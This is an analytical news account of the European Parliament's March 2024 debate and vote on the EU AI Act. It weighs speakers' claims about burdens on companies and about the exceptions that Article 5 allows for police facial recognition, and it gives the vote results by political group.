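In his closing speech, Benifei spent far longer on funding than on powerful AI models. He wanted the EU to complete the capital markets union, a long-running plan to make investing across borders as easy as investing within one country. A start-up in Turin could then raise money more easily from a Dutch pension fund.

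The EU has moved faster on shared supercomputers than on the other measures Benifei called for. In 2024 it changed the rules of its joint supercomputing programme to allow "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to the machines, and by October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites. The capital markets union remains unfinished. The Commission relaunched it in 2025 as the "savings and investments union", but governments still disagree about issues such as common supervision.

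Benifei complained that Meloni's government, like those of other countries, had not yet committed money to AI. On the same day, Meloni announced a €1 billion AI investment fund backed by the state-controlled lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. His criticism was still defensible that afternoon, because the money had been announced but not allocated. Italy's national AI law, passed in September 2025, authorised up to €1 billion of investment in companies working on AI and related technologies.

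## How did the Commission and other members respond?

Most speakers praised the Act, and several of them had helped to negotiate it. Among the critics, some, mainly from the centre-right and liberal groups, feared that the law would burden European companies, while others, mainly on the left, feared that it would let governments watch people in public. According to the European Parliament's record, Benifei partly answered the worry about companies when he spoke again near the end, but he did not mention surveillance.

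### The case for accepting the deal

Thierry Breton, speaking for the Commission, presented the Act as a balance between managing risks and promoting innovation. He said the EU was regulating only where there was a risk, so low-risk uses, which were by far the most numerous, would face no barriers. That is broadly right, although some duties apply to every general-purpose model, even harmless ones. He also stressed enforcement, which he said set the Act apart from voluntary frameworks in other countries.

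Breton was less convincing on elections. He said the Act would immediately help protect that year's votes through the AI Pact, the scheme for voluntary early compliance. But the first companies signed the pact's pledges in September 2024, three months after the European elections.

Deirdre Clune, an Irish member speaking for the European People's Party (EPP), expected the Act to encourage innovation by giving companies legal certainty and a level playing field. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member speaking for the S&D group, said Parliament had "held its ground" under enormous pressure from corporate interests. He added that if the law had shortcomings, it was not because Parliament had failed to fight. He called EU lawmaking too opaque and said the Council was "in debt with its citizens".

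Vitanov had a point, since Parliament's committees debate and vote in public while diplomats do most of the Council's work in private. But Parliament's negotiators also took part in the closed trilogues that produced the final deal.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, admitted that the law was weaker than Parliament had wanted. He would have liked a complete ban on facial recognition, but he preferred this law to "an AI Wild West". He saw gains in the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, the fundamental rights assessment and the rules for general-purpose models. Members could no longer improve the text, and rejecting it would have lost those gains, at least for a time.

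### Would the law burden companies?

Axel Voss, a German EPP member speaking for the Legal Affairs Committee, said that such a complicated law would suit a leading AI nation, which Europe was not. He warned that the EU should not become the world's parking-ticket office. He found the wording unclear and wanted guidelines quickly, one interpretation for the whole EU, and a search for overlaps with other laws. He also wanted the EU's data protection law changed to give developers better access to personal data for training.

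Svenja Hahn, a German who had negotiated for the liberal Renew group, said that big technology companies would cope with the bureaucracy and unclear rules more easily than small ones. A firm that cannot tell whether its product is high-risk needs a lawyer, who may charge a small firm as much as a large one. The Act does offer small companies some relief, such as simpler documentation and priority access to "regulatory sandboxes". Only firms that get a place in a sandbox can test a product there under an authority's supervision and have the supervisors explain unclear articles.

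Dita Charanzová, a Czech member from Renew, accepted the Act's guardrails but said it "must not tie the hands of our companies". Pablo Arias Echeverría, a Spanish member from the EPP, said regulation was not enough when Europe was competing with the United States, which he said had no regulatory limits on innovation. This was an exaggeration, because although the United States had no general AI law, an order by President Biden in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests.

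Clune and Voss, who sat in the same political group, disagreed about whether the Act provided legal certainty. Voss has proved closer to the truth, since the lack of technical standards was one of the official reasons for delaying the high-risk duties in 2026.

In his opening speech, Benifei had said he wanted to increase the informed use of AI, not discourage it. In his closing turn, he agreed with Arias Echeverría that regulation alone would not put Europe in the lead, and called for investment and shared supercomputers. He did not discuss compliance costs or unclear wording. More investment might help a start-up grow, but it would not clarify which rules apply to its product. Breton came closer to what Voss had asked for in his second turn, when he promised guidelines, codes of practice, technical standards and clarity about how the Act fits with other laws.

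### The critics of surveillance

Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member speaking for The Left group, said that the text permitted biometric tracking of citizens and that the profits of the richest had prevailed over safety. She blamed the Commission president, who she said was desperate to be first at something. She said it would be better to come second than to signal that snooping on citizens was acceptable.

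Cornelia Ernst, a German from the same group, welcomed the better protection of workers. But she said that a long list of exceptions had hollowed out Parliament's ban on live facial recognition, and that the Act lacked bans on AI in migration and border control.

Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan member who belonged to no political group, said the exceptions "open the door to hard-core authoritarianism". She recalled that Spain had spied on Catalans with Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over a phone, and asked how anyone could believe that governments wanted the exceptions in good faith.

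Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Pirate Party who sat with the Greens, said that cameras could scan people's faces everywhere in Europe and that a mistaken match could lead to arrest. He said software could also report people's unusual behaviour to the police, and officials could use unscientific face analysis to accuse them of lying. In his view, the Act did not ban governments from using any of these technologies, but regulated in detail how to introduce them.

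Sandra Pereira, a Portuguese member of The Left, also objected to the exceptions, but she was mainly worried about work. She expected companies to use AI to exploit workers further, and called for shorter hours, higher wages and earlier retirement.

### What Article 5 lets the police do

Live facial recognition software measures every face that passes a camera and compares it with the faces on a list. Article 5 bans the police from using it in publicly accessible places, except where strictly necessary for one of three purposes, which appear in the European Parliament's summary of the adopted text:

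- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a terrorist attack or, under the full wording of the Act, another specific and imminent threat to life;
- finding or identifying a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

An annex lists 16 kinds of crime for the last purpose, including murder, rape, armed robbery and environmental crime. Pickpocketing is not on the list, so the police could not scan a crowd for a pickpocket.

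Each member state decides whether to allow any of the three uses, and must pass a national law if it does, because the Act does not itself give the police this power.

If a country has passed such a law and its police want to search for a kidnapped girl at a railway station, they must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They also need permission from a judge or an independent authority, and must limit the search to the necessary time and place. In an emergency they can start first, but they must ask for permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. They may not arrest someone, or take any other decision that harms a person legally, solely because the software reports a match.

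Konečná left out the general ban when she said the text permits biometric tracking. The law professor Douwe Korff more precisely called the rule an "in-principle prohibition" with complex conditions and exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*.

Ernst's criticism holds up better, because 16 kinds of crime are a long list even if three purposes are not. She was also right about migration. Under the Act, authorities may use lie detectors to question migrants and software to assess the risk a traveller poses, subject to the conditions for high-risk systems. So Tudorache was mistaken when he said in his closing speech that Parliament had added prohibitions on migration and border management.

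Ponsatí wrongly blamed the Council for introducing the exceptions, since the Commission's 2021 proposal already contained similar ones. Her example of Pegasus points to a bigger gap, which is that the Act does not apply to AI used only for national security. An intelligence service could therefore use live facial recognition for that purpose without meeting any of the conditions in Article 5.

Breyer was right about two of the three technologies he named. The Act does not ban software that detects unusual behaviour in a crowd, and it bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, so officials may still use it to look for lies. He went too far on facial recognition, because it would be illegal for the police to scan everywhere all the time. His slogan, "one wanted, everyone monitored" (in translation), does describe places where a search is legal, because the software has to measure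 every passenger's face to find the girl at the station.

Some supporters described the Act less accurately than its critics did. Fabio Massimo Castaldo, an Italian from Renew, listed facial recognition among the uses the Act would ban and mentioned no exceptions. Lagodinsky said that indiscriminate mass surveillance was no longer possible. That is mostly true of live identification by the police, but the rules are looser when police run the same kind of software on recorded footage.

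The Act classifies such retrospective searches as high-risk but does not ban them. The police must have a specific target and ask for permission within 48 hours, though they need no permission to first identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. According to the European Parliament's December 2023 press release on the deal, they could search only for people suspected or convicted of a "serious crime". Article 26 of the final Act requires only "a criminal offence", so police could search recordings for a pickpocket even though they may not use live cameras to look for one.

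In January 2024, Hahn complained about changes that appeared in the legal text after the negotiators reached their deal. She called the result an "attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*. She was milder in the March debate, saying that Parliament had been unable to get a ban on live biometric surveillance past the member states but had secured important legal hurdles.

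### Benifei's pledge to fight the Council

In October 2022, Benifei and Tudorache proposed a much wider ban, with none of the Commission's exceptions, that also covered retrospective identification, according to The Good Lobby's *Biometric mass surveillance*. At an event that Patrick Breyer moderated, Benifei explained that Parliament had to propose a very comprehensive ban because the Council's position was so different, according to Breyer's website.

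On 13 June 2023, he told Parliament that biometric surveillance cameras had no proven benefit for public safety but carried proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error, especially for women, children and people who are not white. According to the European Parliament's record of that debate, he pledged that Parliament's team would fight the Council in the coming months to defend its approach. He also criticised "worrying words" (in translation) from interior ministers, including Italy's Matteo Piantedosi.

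The next day Parliament adopted a total ban on live facial recognition in public places. Negotiators from all seven political groups had agreed on it beforehand, according to *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), a statement by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The EPP nevertheless proposed an amendment that would have let police use the technology to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and detect criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. Members rejected it, and Benifei accused the EPP of politicising the issue, as Euronews (2023) reported. The final Act contains exceptions very similar to those in the amendment.

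On 15 November 2023, Benifei was still saying that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*. That month, however, Parliament was seriously considering accepting limited live identification in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*.

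Benifei did not mention live facial recognition in either of his speaking turns in March 2024. He did not tell members that Parliament had given up its total ban, or explain what it had gained in exchange. According to Baccini, he told reporters on the day of the vote that the text "very much reflects the priorities of the European Parliament". This was true of much of the law, but not of its rules on live facial recognition.

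Benifei gave his fullest explanation later, in an article for an Italian law journal, *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (2025). He recalls that the Council worried about the authorities' freedom to act on security and public order, and that some member states insisted on broad exceptions to Article 5. He writes that Parliament firmly rejected these demands, and that the hardest discussions were about how to define the exceptions, what would trigger them and what minimum safeguards to set. Parliament may well have made the exceptions narrower than some governments wanted. But he also describes a ban on biometric identification in public places as non-negotiable for Parliament, and never plainly states that Parliament accepted exceptions to it.

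By July 2026, Benifei was defending the Act's limits against the government of his own country, Italy. Its draft decree for applying the Act would let the authorities collect biometric data from everyone passing through places such as squares and stadiums, and keep it for seven days in case a crime occurred. Benifei said the decree risked allowing mass collection "contrary to the spirit of European legislation" and announced an urgent question to the Commission, according to *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026).

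The Italian government argued that collecting the data and recognising people are separate stages, and that recognition would happen only after a crime. The distinction is weak, because software has to measure a face before anyone can store it as biometric data. Italy's data protection authority asked the government to state explicitly that analysis could begin only after a crime, and found the definition of the places too broad. A Commission spokesperson restated the ban on live identification. However, as a submission to the Italian Chamber of Deputies (2026) points out, the dispute is largely about later searches, which the Act treats as high-risk.

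### The right

Speakers for the groups furthest to the right mostly welcomed the law. Kosma Złotowski, a Pole speaking for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), was pleased with the lighter duties for small companies and with what he called real guarantees for civil rights and privacy. He said Europe also had to educate, invest and innovate, and hoped the Act would not hinder this.

Jean-Lin Lacapelle, a French member speaking for the Identity and Democracy group, thought the law necessary, citing a fake video of Marine Le Pen speaking Russian. He praised the exceptions that the left attacked, because they would help police find kidnapping victims and investigate terrorist threats. He also welcomed the left's failure to get a ban on using AI to predict irregular border crossings. He still saw serious gaps in the text, and said that Europe had to avoid being squeezed between China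 and the United States.

Vincenzo Sofo, an Italian ECR member, supported the bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work as protection against a "Big Brother" society. But he was concerned about political bias, and complained that Google's image generator was so full of "woke" algorithms that it would not even create pictures of white men. Google had paused the generator's pictures of people in February, after it produced historically inaccurate images and refused some requests for pictures of white people. The Act does not require image generators to be politically neutral.

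### The vote and the reactions

On 13 March, 523 members voted for the Act, 46 voted against and 49 abstained. The table uses the European Parliament's voting data to show how the political groups voted.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 153 | 1 | 4 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew | 80 | 2 | 7 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 |
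| Identity and Democracy | 41 | 1 | 11 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 | 8 | 13 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| Members without a group | 20 | 7 | 9 |

The Left was the only group in which most members voted against the Act. Konečná, Ernst, Ponsatí, Breyer and Pereira all voted against it, according to the European Parliament's roll call. Four of the six Greens who voted against it were members of Pirate parties.

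The Act lost far less support over worries about the burden on companies. Voss, Charanzová, Arias Echeverría, Złotowski, Lacapelle and Sofo all voted for it. Hahn, who had criticised the bureaucracy and the surveillance rules, abstained. Six of the seven Renew members who abstained were German, including Jan-Christoph Oetjen, who had chaired most of the debate.

Breton celebrated online with the words "Democracy one, Lobby zero", according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024).

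Human rights groups had already criticised the deal when negotiators reached it in December 2023. In Amnesty International's *EU*, Mher Hakobyan, the organisation's adviser on AI, said that the three institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance". EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) was less severe, acknowledging that the deal protected some fundamental rights but saying that the Act as a whole had not lived up to its potential.

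Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* made the same objection as Breyer, that the Act mostly sets conditions for such surveillance instead of banning it. Those conditions could make the technology look respectable to governments that had not yet tried it. But a government that wants its police to use live facial recognition must now get its parliament to pass a law allowing it, and without that law the ban applies to its police in full.
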